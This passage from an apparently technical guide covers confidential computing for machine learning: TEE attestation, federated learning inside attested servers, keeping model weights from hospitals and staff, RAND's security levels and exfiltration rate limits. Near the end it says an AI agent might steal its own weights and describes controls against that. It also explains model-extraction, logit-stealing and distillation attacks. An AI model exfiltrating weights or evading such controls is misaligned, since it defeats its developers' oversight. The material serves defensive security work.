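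**Which versions to accept.** The project should record the oldest acceptable firmware versions for the processor and the GPU, and check machines against them whenever the KMS receives a request. AMD's security bulletins list the version values to require (AMD, 2026). According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, new verification data is available as soon as Intel discloses a flaw, but by default a verifier receives it 12 months later unless it requests the "early" version. Until February 10, 2027, a KMS with default settings may therefore accept a machine without the fixes for the TDX flaws that Intel disclosed on February 10, 2026. The hospitals should choose "early", even if a job sometimes has to wait for the cloud company to install an update.

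**What to do after a disclosure.** The hospitals and the developer should agree on these steps before training starts:

1. Stop releasing keys until someone has checked whether the attack affects the project's hardware. A running job already has its keys, so the team must also decide whether to stop it.
2. Find out what access the attack requires. If an update fixes it, install the update and raise the minimum version. If it is a physical attack with no fix, ask the cloud company who has had access to the machine.
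3. Remove suspect machines from the KMS's list immediately. Sakurai notes that the chipmaker's own revocation may take time.
4. Search the KMS logs for keys released to unfamiliar processor numbers or at unexpected times. This is possible only if the KMS has recorded the full report for every request.
5. Replace every key that a suspect machine held, including those for checkpoints and network connections. Encrypt the files again under new keys and delete the old copies.
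6. If an attacker may have received a data key, treat the records or weights as stolen. A new key can't protect a file that the attacker has already copied.

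## Running federated training inside attested servers

Attestation is useful in federated learning too, because a client can't normally check what the coordinating server does. Hospital A can read the training script that runs on its own machine, but it has to trust the developer's claim that the server deletes its update after averaging. Differential privacy has the same weakness if the server adds the noise, as it did for Google's earlier keyboard models. Daly and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that users and outside auditors had little ability to verify such work on the server.

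Secure aggregation reduces how much clients must trust the server, but it doesn't stop the server from creating fake clients. A server inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) can prove which program it is running, so clients can read that program, including the part that adds the noise, before they send anything.

### Papaya: a TEE that adds up the masks

Meta built an early system of this kind for phones. In *Papaya*, Huba, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) explain that sending every update into the TEE would be too slow. They estimated that transferring 1,000 updates for a 20 MB model would take about 6.5 seconds.

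Papaya therefore keeps the updates outside the TEE. Each phone adds a random mask to its update and sends the result to an ordinary server. The phone sends the TEE only the 16-byte seed that generates the mask. Suppose three phones have the values 20, −30 and 30 and choose the masks 417, 85 and 640. They send 437, 55 and 670, which add up to 162 modulo 1,000. The TEE adds up the masks, also modulo 1,000, and gives the server only the total, 142. The server subtracts this from 162 and gets 20, the sum of the original values.

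The phones don't need each other's keys, so they can join and finish at any time. Huba and colleagues trained a next-word model this way on a population of nearly 100 million Android phones, up to five times faster than in synchronized rounds. Asynchronous training was also fairer to people with a lot of text, because synchronized systems often save time by discarding the slowest phones, which tend to have the most training examples. In the table, lower perplexity is better.

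| Method | Hours for 1 million updates | Perplexity for the phones with the most data |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized, waits for every phone | 130.6 | 47.8 |
| Synchronized, discards the slowest | 18.6 | 73.2 |
| Asynchronous | 18.3 | 38.5 |

Papaya hid individual updates from Meta but revealed their exact sum, because Huba and colleagues left differential privacy for future work. Eichner and colleagues add that outsiders couldn't verify the system. Their own proposal, which Google published in 2024, runs every step that handles unprotected data inside TEEs, including adding the noise for differential privacy, and lets outsiders inspect the code.

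Google used this design for statistics before using it for training. The first deployment was in Gboard, its Android keyboard, according to Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use*. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describes a later deployment for the Recorder app, in which a small language model inside a TEE sorts transcripts by topic and Google sees only noisy counts.

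### From a phone to a trained model

In September 2026, Google described a version that trains models. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, explain how it works:

1. Google publishes an access policy, which lists every program that may ever process the data. The policy contains the complete Python training program and the hashes of the software that will run it. The program can set a maximum privacy budget.
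2. A phone downloads the policy and a public key from the key management service (KMS), which runs in TEEs. The phone checks that the key comes from genuine KMS software, and that both this software and the policy appear in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts its training data, ties the ciphertext to the policy and uploads it. It has nothing more to do.
4. Once enough uploads have arrived, Google starts the training program in a main TEE, which checks the attestation of other TEEs and gives them part of the work.
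5. The KMS releases decryption keys only to software that the policy lists.
6. The program trains the model, adds the noise and releases the result.

In Google's earlier system, only updates left the phone. Now the raw training data leaves too, in encrypted form, and TEEs decrypt it on Google's servers.

A public transparency log stops Google from showing a strict policy to a security researcher's phone and a lax one to everyone else's. The log is append-only, so anyone can detect an attempt to remove or change an entry. Google uses Rekor, which an independent non-profit operates. Phones reject any policy without proof that it is in the log, so anyone who watches the log can find every policy a phone might accept. They can also rebuild the listed software from its public source code and compare the hashes.

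The log exposes a bad policy but doesn't block it. If Google signed and published a program with far too little noise, phones would accept it, and people would be protected only if someone read the program and reported the problem. Eichner and colleagues suggest that phones could also require an independent auditor's signature. Google's production system did not require one when they last revised their paper in March 2025.

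**Counting the runs.** Google could average out the noise by running the same program many times, so the KMS records how each program has used the data. Several TEEs hold copies of these records and the decryption keys in memory. If Google restarted all the TEEs to erase the records, it would also lose the keys.

Restarting after a crash needs similar care. Suppose a program releases a model every 10 rounds and saves an encrypted recovery file after every round. If it crashes in round 206, it may restart from the file for any round from 200 to 205, but not from the file for round 195, because it would then release the round-200 model a second time with different noise.

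The system deletes the data by letting the keys expire, after which nobody can decrypt the uploads. If the keys last 30 days and collection takes six, the program has 24 days to finish. But outsiders can't verify that the keys expire on time, because the KMS gets the time from Google's own machines. A phone will reject a key if the clock is clearly wrong at upload, but Google could slow the clock afterwards.

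A developer can keep part of the program secret, such as the model's architecture, without weakening the formal privacy guarantee, as long as the secret code handles one person's data at a time and retains no data from one person to the next. Otherwise, the code could copy one person's data into a thousand other people's contributions, and noise meant to hide a single contribution would not be enough to hide all the copies.

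The noise also protects Alice if every other phone is fake, which secure aggregation alone can't do. But any setting that the program calculates from the data needs noise as well. For example, Cheu and colleagues describe a statistics system that limits how many topics each upload can count towards and sets this limit at the 83rd percentile. An attacker could mix Alice's upload with 82 fake ones that contain one topic and 17 that contain two. The limit would then equal the number of topics in Alice's upload. To prevent this, their system calculates the percentile with differential privacy too.

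### Is it still federated learning?

Google's new system would not qualify as federated learning under the 2019 definition, in which each client stores its raw data locally and doesn't transfer it. In their 2024 paper, Daly and colleagues proposed a new definition that doesn't mention where the data is. Clients still solve a learning problem together under a service provider's coordination, but a complete system "should enable clients to maintain full control over their data", over which programs may use it, and how well those programs anonymize it.

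The best argument for the change is that keeping data on the phone never guaranteed privacy. Updates can reveal records, and phone owners couldn't see what the server did with those updates. In the new system, Google should see only the noisy results, and outsiders can check the program that produces them. Daly and colleagues also point out that the term "federated learning" has never been enough to describe a system's privacy.

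However, under the old definition, your messages stay on your phone, which anyone can understand. If a TEE fails now, an attacker gets the messages themselves, whereas in Papaya the attacker would get updates and still have to reconstruct the text. "Full control" also overstates a phone owner's position, because owners can opt out but few will ever read a training program in a public log. Some of the people who proposed the new definition also designed the system that needs it.

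The name "federated learning" matters more to people who approve projects than to engineers. A hospital ethics board that reads it will probably assume the records stay in the building. A project that uses Google's approach should state plainly that encrypted records leave the hospital and that a server decrypts them inside protected hardware.

### What changed for Gboard

The new system uses data from more phones. In the old system, Google trained a Japanese language model for 3,000 rounds over 38 days, with 6,500 phones per round. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, only 8.5 million contributed. Another 20.5 million never received a task, and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. With TEEs, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them. Most of the available phones that didn't upload had no suitable data.

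Running federated training inside attested servers also requires less noise for the same privacy budget. Gboard's training method correlates the noise between rounds, so later noise cancels some of the earlier noise. The privacy budget depends on how many rounds each phone takes part in and how far apart those rounds are. In the old system, Google had to use whichever phones were online, and could only make each one wait six days before taking part again.

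Because all the uploads are in storage, the program can work through them in order. Google had 11.8 million uploads for an English model. Used in groups of 6,500, they last about 1,800 rounds, so no phone has to take part more than three times in 5,000 rounds.

| English model, 5,000 rounds | Old system | With TEEs |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds for any one phone | 8 | 3 |
| Minimum gap between a phone's rounds | 561 | 1,822 |
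| Noise multiplier needed for ρ = 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |

Google then tested an English model on real users, with 3.5 million devices in each arm. The new model had a privacy budget of ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model already in use. People typed about equally fast with both and corrected about the same share of words. Training took three weeks instead of two months.

Daly and colleagues describe this as a privacy budget three times smaller, which is true of ρ. Under the standard conversion with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell by 44%, from about 8.3 for the old model to 4.7 for the new one. An ε of 4.7 is still a fairly weak formal guarantee. In the worst case, an attacker who starts with even odds could guess correctly 99% of the time whether a phone took part, compared with 99.98% for the old model. The more important change for users may be that outsiders can now check that Google added the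 noise.

### Small models and other limits

Google has so far used the system only for models with up to 10 million weights. In 2024, Daly and colleagues put the practical limit for training on phones at 10 to 20 million, so the new system has not yet produced larger models than phones could train. Phones no longer limit model size, but the experiments ran on as few as 14 machines without GPUs. Much larger models may need GPUs and faster communication between the TEEs.

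Google can also see which encrypted uploads the program uses in each round, though not what they contain. Google therefore can't claim the extra privacy that comes from choosing participants at random, which requires the choice to be secret. Daly and colleagues suggest verifiably shuffling the uploads, or having the program request more uploads than it needs and use only some.

The system doesn't prevent leaks through side channels, such as the length of the encrypted data. Eichner and colleagues also excluded physical attacks, partly because these required great sophistication, but TEE.fail has since made them much cheaper. An attacker who could forge the attestation of Google's KMS might get phones to encrypt their data for an impostor. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chipmaker doesn't collude with the operator, but an operator with a stolen attestation key wouldn't need the chipmaker's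 help.

Google has started to reduce this dependence on hardware, but only for statistics. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes a system for Android's SafetyCore service that adds cryptographic secure aggregation to the TEEs. Phones encrypt their values so that the server can add them up but can't decrypt any individual value, even inside a TEE. This works because the statistics are sums. Google's new training system computes gradients from the raw data on the server, so it has to decrypt every record there.

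### Letting clients audit the server

*Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting* (Takagi and Hasegawa, 2025) proposes a different way to stop a server from repeating rounds. In this design, phones compute updates as usual, and a single TEE sums them and adds correlated noise.

Repeating a round is especially dangerous with this kind of noise. Suppose Alice's contribution is 20 and the noise is 7. The server runs the round with Alice and several fake clients that contribute zero, and gets 27. It then restores an earlier copy of the TEE's saved state and runs the round again with only the fake clients. If the noise is the same, the result is 7, and subtracting it reveals Alice's 20. Fresh noise in the repeated round doesn't solve the problem, because it is still correlated with noise from earlier rounds and can help expose those rounds.

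Google prevents this by keeping the state in several TEEs, but if most of them fail at once, the state may be lost. Takagi and Hasegawa instead store it on ordinary disks and have randomly chosen clients audit it in every round. The TEE finishes adding up the updates only after those clients approve the server's proof that it is continuing from the latest state.

A dishonest server can cheat only if the auditors are its accomplices. In a simplified version, if 10% of clients are dishonest and all eight randomly chosen auditors must be dishonest for the server to cheat, the chance is 0.1⁸, or one in 100 million. Takagi and Hasegawa give the same failure rate as an example for their full protocol. The TEE needs relatively little code, which makes it easier to verify, and the extra work for each client is small and constant. But the clients need a trusted list of participants that keeps the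 share of fake ones low, and such a list is hard to create for phones.

### ExclaveFL: a signed record of every step

The designs so far protect clients from the server. In a group of hospitals, a client may also cheat, for example by skipping a data-cleaning step. *ExclaveFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2026) runs every processing step, at the hospitals and on the server, in protected hardware that signs a record containing hashes of the step's input, code and output.

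Suppose Hospital A's training step produces an update with the hash 88, and its next step should add noise. The record for the noise step should list 88 as its input and a new hash, say 31, as its output. The server's averaging step should then list 31. If it lists 88 instead, an auditor can tell that A skipped the noise. The auditor can also check that A used the same dataset in every round, without seeing any patient data.

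ExclaveFL requires the hardware only to run the code correctly and protect the signing key, not to keep the data secret. Someone who reads all the memory in a protected machine still can't forge a record. This makes ExclaveFL less vulnerable to side channels, but it also means the hardware doesn't hide the records or the model from whoever runs the machine. ExclaveFL can detect cheating afterwards but can't prevent it.

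The overhead is modest. In tests with four clients, training GPT-2 took 11,897 seconds instead of 10,721, or 11% longer. An auditor could check simulated records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds in 19 seconds.

The full design needs changes to AMD's firmware, so Guo and colleagues tested a version that keeps the signing key in a security chip emulated in software on the main processor. Even the full design would depend on AMD's attestation keys. Some of the tests ran on EPYC 7763v processors, which belong to the Milan generation. Other researchers have extracted that generation's root seed using only software, so a hospital that controlled its own Milan server might be able to forge its records.

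| Design | What leaves the client | Who can check the process | What someone who reads the TEE's memory can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papaya | Masked updates | Clients check the TEE | Masks, which reveal individual updates |
| Google's 2026 system | Encrypted raw data | Anyone who reads the log and code | Raw data |
| Takagi and Hasegawa | Encrypted updates | Randomly chosen clients | Updates and noise |
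| ExclaveFL | Updates, with noise if the project adds it | An auditor with the signed records | Whatever that machine processes |

### How the hospitals could use these ideas

Eichner and colleagues expect central TEEs to make training across institutions much simpler. For our three hospitals, Google's system would need fewer parts.

The hospitals could write one access policy that names the approved image, the training program, the maximum privacy budget and the number of runs. Their IT departments can compare the policy's hash over the phone to check that everyone has the same version, so they don't need a public log for that. A log might still be worthwhile if regulators or patient groups want to check the project.

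Each hospital can keep its own KMS, as recommended earlier, and use it to count the runs. The developer can't reset a counter on a hospital's machine, so the hospitals don't need Google's group of replicated TEEs. The training program should have all three KMSs record each release before it happens. After a crash, it should continue from the latest encrypted checkpoint and never release the same model twice with different noise.

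The hospitals also have an advantage over Google because all 10,000 records probably fit in the TEE's memory. The program can load them all at the start and choose random batches there, so the cloud company wouldn't see from the storage traffic which records a batch contains. The hospitals might then be able to claim the privacy benefit of random sampling, as long as memory access patterns don't reveal the choices. They should also release only the final model, since every intermediate model gives an attacker more information.

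If the hospitals don't trust the data centre's physical security, they should keep the records on site and put only the coordinating server in a TEE. A successful attack on the hardware would then expose their updates, which are much harder to exploit than 10,000 readable records. With only three clients, every hospital can check every round, so they don't need to choose auditors at random. If they also worry that one of them might skip steps in the training, they could add ExclaveFL's signed records, since its prototype builds on NVIDIA FLARE, the kind of software they would use to run the rounds.

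## Keeping model weights from participants, hosts and staff

If the hospitals keep their records on site, the developer has to send them its model, even if the coordinating server runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). As *EIFL* (2026) notes, every client receives the current model at the start of each round, and an administrator at any hospital can copy it from memory or disk. Encrypting the connection doesn't prevent this, because the hospital is the intended recipient. *Offsite-Tuning* (Xiao, Lin and Han, 2023) concludes that federated learning protects the data but not the model.

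A client might even join just to get the model. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (2023) calls such a client a free-rider. The three hospitals are unlikely to steal the model, but an intruder or a dishonest contractor at any of them could copy it, so the weights are only as safe as the least secure hospital.

### Sending clients less than the whole model

To keep the model secret from the hospitals, the developer has to withhold part of it. Training only an adapter isn't enough, because each hospital still needs the frozen weights.

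Split learning divides the network between Hospital A and the developer's server, so the hospital never receives the server's layers. The hospital runs the first few layers on its records and sends the results, called activations, to the server. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss and returns the gradient for the activations, which the hospital needs to train its own layers.

However, the gradient reveals something about those layers. Suppose the server's part is a single linear layer with the secret weights v = (2, −1). The hospital sends the activations (1, 1) and the right answer, 3. The server predicts 2 − 1 = 1, and with a squared loss it returns 2 × (1 − 3) × v = (−8, 4), which is the secret weights multiplied by −4. The hospital doesn't know the multiplier, but it can find it with a second query that uses different activations. A patient's record can leak from a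 gradient in much the same way.

*Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* reports that this kind of theft also works on deeper networks. When the server kept five layers of VGG-11, an image network, a malicious client could build a copy with over 90% accuracy on small photographs, less than 2 percentage points below the original. The server can refuse to answer prediction queries, but it can't withhold the gradients without stopping the training. Split learning also requires a constant connection, and the server can also learn about the records from the activations.

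Offsite tuning avoids this exchange. The developer sends the data owner exact copies of the model's first and last few layers, along with an emulator, which is a compressed substitute for the middle layers. The data owner trains only the first and last layers, using the frozen emulator to get approximate gradients, and returns them to the developer, who puts them into the full model. Xiao and colleagues make the emulator by keeping only some evenly spaced middle layers. If they have enough computing power, they also train the kept layers to imitate the full middle section.

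They tested the method on several language and vision models. The table gives the average results on eight question-answering tests for two of the language models.

| Model | GPT2-XL | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model before fine-tuning | 41.9% | 42.5% |
| Fine-tuned emulator, which the data owner can keep | 45.4% | 46.6% |
| Full model with the returned layers | 48.3% | 49.0% |
| Full model, fine-tuned directly | 49.9% | 49.9% |

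Offsite tuning is only about one percentage point less accurate than direct fine-tuning. But the full model is also less than 3 points more accurate than the emulator the hospital can keep. On science exam questions, the GPT2-XL emulator scored 92.7% and the full model 93.2%, so a hospital with an easy task could use the emulator instead. A cruder emulator would protect the model better but give less accurate gradients. *ScaleOT* (2024), a later version of the method, also requires the fine-tuned emulator to perform worse than the full model.

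*PEMA* (2023) notes that the emulator is still a third of the original model's size and takes a lot of computing to produce. For a model with 7 billion weights, each hospital would need to run an emulator with over 2 billion. The returned layers are also updates, so they need the same protection against gradient inversion as any other updates.

### Closing the client's machine

The developer can send the whole model if each hospital trains it inside a TEE. Parvanov and Shah explain how to do this with Intel's SGX and OpenFL, an open-source system for federated learning. The hospital owns the machine but shouldn't be able to read the protected memory. Attestation lets the developer check that the model is going to a genuine TEE, and lets the hospital check that the code is the version it approved.

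Casella, Colonnelli and colleagues (2024), in *A Performance Analysis for Confidential Federated Learning*, ran the complete, unmodified training program inside SGX with one server and three clients, and encrypted the disks and connections. Training took at most about twice as long as it did without these protections, with no loss of accuracy. However, their largest model had only 11 million weights, and they trained it without GPUs.

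They also had to tune the software. Each thread could reserve 64 MB of memory, and PyTorch started eight threads per processor core. On a 40-core processor, the threads could together reserve about 20 GB, more than the 16 GB available inside the TEE. Performance was best with 40 threads in total.

Larger models need GPUs. NVIDIA FLARE's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing* describes a confidential virtual machine that runs on the client's premises. Nobody can log in, and a firewall blocks every connection that isn't on an approved list. The machine receives the key to its encrypted disk only after the processor passes attestation, and training starts only after a second check that includes the GPU.

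The hospital, as host, can still read the application logs and edit a configuration folder that affects how the program behaves. The developer must therefore make sure that no log contains weights and that no setting can switch on unencrypted checkpoints.

The hospital also has reason to worry, because it would be running a machine it can't inspect, with its patients' records on the attached disk. NVIDIA FLARE's design assumes that everyone trusts whoever builds the machine's image. If the developer builds it, the hospital should insist on a reproducible build and put its own firewall outside the machine.

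A client TEE is weakest against the client itself, because the hospital has physical access to the machine. Casella and colleagues used 3rd Generation Xeon processors, which the WireTap and Battering RAM attacks later broke with cheap devices on the memory bus. The TEE should stop a curious administrator or malware, but the developer can't rely on it to stop a hospital determined to steal the model.

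### Contracts and watermarks

A contract can forbid copying, require the hospitals to delete old models, and let the developer audit their systems. A watermark, which is a hidden pattern in the model that its owner can later detect, can help the developer enforce the contract. For example, the model might be trained to give prearranged answers to a set of secret inputs. *FuSeFL* (2025) mentions watermarks as a way to protect ownership of a model that some untrusted clients receive.

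Watermarking a model does not prevent copying. According to *FLClear* (2025), the server usually embeds the watermark to establish who owns the shared model. If three hospitals receive the same weights, this watermark could show that a leaked model came from their project, but not which hospital leaked it. The developer also needs a suspected copy to test, and may never get one if the thief uses the model privately.

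| Remedy | What a hospital can copy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters only | All the frozen weights | Slightly less flexible training | Doesn't hide the model |
| Split learning | The first layers | Constant communication | Gradients reveal the server's layers |
| Offsite tuning | The end layers and the emulator | Building the emulator; some accuracy | The emulator may be good enough to use |
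| TEE at each client | Nothing, if the hardware holds | Special hardware; slower training | The client has physical access |
| Contract and watermark | Everything | Legal work and audits | Secret copying |

If the hospitals will receive the finished diagnostic model anyway, a contract is probably enough to protect the weights. A developer with a more valuable model should prefer one central confidential machine to three client machines, because the weights are then at only one site. But the hospitals would have to let their encrypted records leave their premises. The project has to decide whether moving the records or moving the weights would do more harm if the hardware failed to protect them.

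### RAND's five security levels

A developer that trains alone on its own or a rented cluster doesn't have to protect the weights from clients, but it still has to protect them from intruders, the cloud company and its own staff. RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Should stop | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant staff have access, and a log records it |
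| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | Weights stay on servers, encrypted; staff log in with hardware security keys |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Narrow interfaces to the weights; two people approve changes to sensitive code |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; confidential computing; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except for those serving users |

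Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. RAND also asks for two independent layers of defence at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. A strong layer in one place doesn't make up for a gap elsewhere, such as a forgotten copy of the weights on a less secure server. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 impossible with existing technology.

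The experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step. For SL4 and SL5, RAND sets three conditions:

1. The TEE must protect against physical attacks.
2. The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
3. The TEE must run only approved, audited and signed code, which may output the model's answers but never the weights or the key.

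GPUs did not meet the physical-security condition when RAND published its report. The other conditions are easier to meet for a finished model than for one still in training. A large training run uses many machines, and if one fails, its replacement needs the key too. The auditors must also check how the program encrypts its checkpoints.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner of a dangerous model may want to isolate its weights from the start of pretraining, so that even the owner can't access them directly. Their design covers only inference, and they don't explain how to train a model that way.

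### What the SL5 standard requires

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's highest security level into more detailed requirements. It is a preliminary draft from March 2026 by members of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. The standard assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion.

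Under the standard, training takes place on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in smaller isolated areas of that network called Weight Enclaves. Only tested and signed code can run there, and hardware restricts how fast data can leave. Each enclave must fit in one facility, and larger transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media.

This limit makes it hard to train one model at several sites. A full gradient has as many numbers as the model has weights, so a connection fast enough to exchange gradients is also fast enough for someone to steal the model. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that some kinds of training could synchronise once a day by carrying disks between sites, but leave the problem open. Federated averaging conflicts with the limit even more directly, because the server sends out the whole model in every round.

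The draft concentrates on requirements that take years to meet. The buildings need electromagnetic shielding, double-door entrances and walls that prevent eavesdropping. Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present whenever anyone is in the protected area. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

The chips may take longest, because new security features can take years to develop. The standard requires an accelerator that can keep the host out of its memory by itself, but NVIDIA's Blackwell still depends on the processor's TEE for this. The accelerator must also prevent composition attacks, in which the host combines harmless operations into a harmful one. For example, the host might use an approved copying operation to move weights into the area reserved for answers, then an approved export operation to send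 them out. One possible defence is firmware that allows operations only in an approved order.

The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. Security leaders from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, but this doesn't commit their companies to following it.

### What developers have committed to

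Developers have published more about running models confidentially than about training them that way. elsiejang1's *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* collects several examples. In May 2024, OpenAI called for extending trusted computing from processors to AI accelerators. The same month, Google DeepMind included confidential computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips, in the highest security level of its safety framework.

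A Google representative said in October 2025 that TPUs didn't yet support confidential computing. Amazon's Trainium chips also seemed to lack an equivalent to NVIDIA's protection, and NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs didn't support confidential computing for large-scale training. Anthropic used all three companies' chips to train and run its models. None of these statements describes a frontier model trained entirely in confidential hardware.

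In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, who also worked on RAND's report, criticises the commitments that companies had made by 2025. DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, which would leave those models exposed to crime syndicates and insiders. OpenAI did not commit to specific security measures for models that could make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo argues that companies underinvest because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and fear falling behind competitors.

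The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and its security chapter covers only the most capable models. Developers who sign it agree to keep track of all copies of unreleased weights, encrypt them in storage and transit, and restrict the interfaces that give access to them. They also agree to use confidential computing where appropriate, so a developer could argue that it isn't appropriate for its training cluster.

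### Staff and AI agents with legitimate access

Encryption can keep the weights from people who don't need them, but researchers need to work with the weights to diagnose training problems, study what happens inside the model, and fine-tune it for new tasks. RAND notes that popular debugging and interpretability software gives its users full access to the weights, which makes copying them trivial.

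RAND suggests three alternatives for SL3. Researchers can use a narrow interface, run any code they like on a server with limited output, or work in a closed room with an isolated computer and no devices of their own. The closed room allows the most freedom but is expensive and hard to scale.

A narrow interface offers only functions that the security team has reviewed. For ordinary use, it can accept and return text. For fine-tuning, RAND proposes one function that runs the model forward and another that returns gradients for the inputs. This is similar to split learning, and the attack on split learning shows why RAND would open these functions only to trusted researchers.

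Harmless-looking functions can also leak the weights. If a function returns one weight at a time, a researcher can call it repeatedly to copy them all. A function that lets the researcher choose the loss is just as dangerous, because the researcher can define the loss as "the value of weight number 17" and the function will return that weight.

Two-person approval prevents a single insider, or someone with one stolen account, from changing the code that guards the weights. It works only if nobody can bypass it, for instance through an emergency option that skips review. At SL4, RAND adds a delay of at least 24 hours, so that an attacker who controls two employees' laptops can't propose and approve a change overnight. The SL5 standard suggests splitting cryptographic keys between people, which makes it technically impossible for one person to act alone.

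Logs can reveal a theft while there is still time to respond, but they don't stop it. RAND recommends that reviewers check a sample of sensitive activity and that software look for unusual traffic. It also recommends adding up each user's activity over many sessions, because a thief could otherwise stay below the alarm threshold by taking a little each day. At SL4, the logs go through a one-way connection to a separate network, where an intruder can't erase them.

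| Control | What it prevents | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow interface | Copying with ordinary tools | Queries that reveal weights indirectly |
| Two-person approval | A change by one insider | Collusion, or a careless reviewer |
| Limit on outgoing data | A quick theft, even if nobody notices it | Theft of a small model, or a very patient thief |
| Logging | Nothing directly | A theft that ends before anyone reads the log |

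RAND also limits how many people have each kind of access at SL3. Up to 100 may run their own code with limited output, 50 may use the isolated computer and 20 may copy the weights. Some of the experts thought the weights couldn't be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

**AI agents.** AI research agents write and run far more code than people can review line by line. Thiergart and colleagues let agents run experiments in confined environments outside the Weight Enclaves. The model that powers an agent runs inside an enclave, but the agent can't run new code there unless the code has been tested and signed. Interactive coding is forbidden in the enclaves, which will make some debugging much slower.

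An agent might also try to steal weights, including its own, because its goals differ from the developer's or because someone has manipulated it, for example by hiding malicious instructions in a document or code that it reads. The standard requires screening of all outside data, but Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet detect such attacks reliably. They describe misaligned models as a distinct insider threat and expect many of the defences against spies to help, but their draft contains no measures specifically for such models.

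Until it does, developers should at least give each agent its own account and count its output towards a shared limit. They also shouldn't let one agent give the second approval for another's code. Two agents that run on the same model may share the same flaw, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people.

### How long it would take to copy the weights

A limit on outgoing data is useful because it doesn't depend on recognising the thief. The calculation is simple:

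time to copy = size of the copy / permitted outgoing rate

A model with 500 billion weights at 2 bytes each takes up 1,000 GB. RAND gives the example of a server that can send out 400 KB per hour. (This is about 111 bytes per second, though RAND's text gives about 100 bits per second.) At that rate, copying the model would take 2.5 million hours, or 285 years.

RAND also suggests a quota of 1 GB per month for each approved researcher, with perhaps 50 accounts in total. Copying the model through one account would take 83 years, but 50 thieves working together, or one intruder with access to all 50 accounts, would need much less time.

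A thief may not need a full copy of the weights. Rounding each weight to 4 bits reduces a model with 500 billion weights to 250 GB, and the model may still work well. If it is a mixture-of-experts model, a quarter of the weights might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities.

| What the thief copies | Size | One account, 1 GB per month | 50 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights, 16-bit | 1,000 GB | 83 years | 20 months |
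| All weights, 4-bit | 250 GB | 21 years | 5 months |
| A quarter of the weights, 4-bit | 62.5 GB | 5 years | 5 to 6 weeks |

A quota that looks safe for each person can therefore be far too high for the whole company. RAND's other guideline for SL3 limits total output to less than 1% of the weights' size per year. RAND also advises developers to assume that the useful size is at least ten times smaller than the actual size, so the limit for this model is 1% of 100 GB, or 1 GB per year for everyone combined. At that rate, extracting even the smallest copy in the table would take over 60 years.

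Such a strict limit leaves little room for ordinary work, and the experts argued about whether it was practical. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the protected area and sending out only what people need, such as a summary of an experiment instead of its raw output. They don't specify an exact limit, which they say should depend on the model's size and the likely attackers.

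Limits on outgoing data are less effective for small models, because their weights are no bigger than ordinary research output. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 3.5 GB at 4 bits per weight, so someone with a quota of 1 GB per month could copy it out in three and a half months. If the hospitals' diagnostic network has 10 million weights at 2 bytes each, it takes up 20 MB, which a thief could copy out in 50 hours even under RAND's limit of 400 KB per hour. The hospital project should therefore rely on encryption and a fixed training program that nobody can use interactively.

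### What leaves by permitted routes

A model can also leak through its answers to authorised users. Many interfaces return a score for each possible next token along with the text. The model's last layer computes these scores by multiplying a short list of internal numbers by a large table of weights.

If a model has only three possible tokens and two internal numbers, its last layer has two columns of three weights, and every list of scores is a mixture of those columns. All the lists therefore lie on one plane through zero, which an attacker can work out from two different lists. This reveals the last layer, apart from the choice of coordinates on the plane. For a model with 50,000 tokens and 4,096 internal numbers, the attacker needs at least 4,096 lists. The last layer then has about 205 million weights, or 3% of the weights in a 7-billion-weight model.

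Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, whom RAND cites, used this kind of attack on commercial models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The attack doesn't recover the deeper layers. A developer can make it harder by returning only text, or by adding small random changes to the scores, as RAND recommends at SL4.

Distillation copies the model's behaviour instead of its weights. The attacker asks the model a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A million answers of 500 tokens each make up about 2 GB of text, far less than a 1,000 GB model. At RAND's estimate of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the answers would cost less than $2,500 to generate. The new model is usually weaker than the original, but it may be good enough for the attacker's purpose.

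Limits meant to stop someone copying the weights are too loose to stop distillation. RAND recommends limiting how much each account can use the model, looking for suspicious patterns across accounts, and blocking users who seem to be distilling it. But a patient attacker with many accounts can look much like a group of ordinary customers, and RAND describes these AI-specific defences as new and less reliable than its other measures. Under the SL5 standard, the model's outputs count as critical assets too, and only people on the isolated network can use the model.

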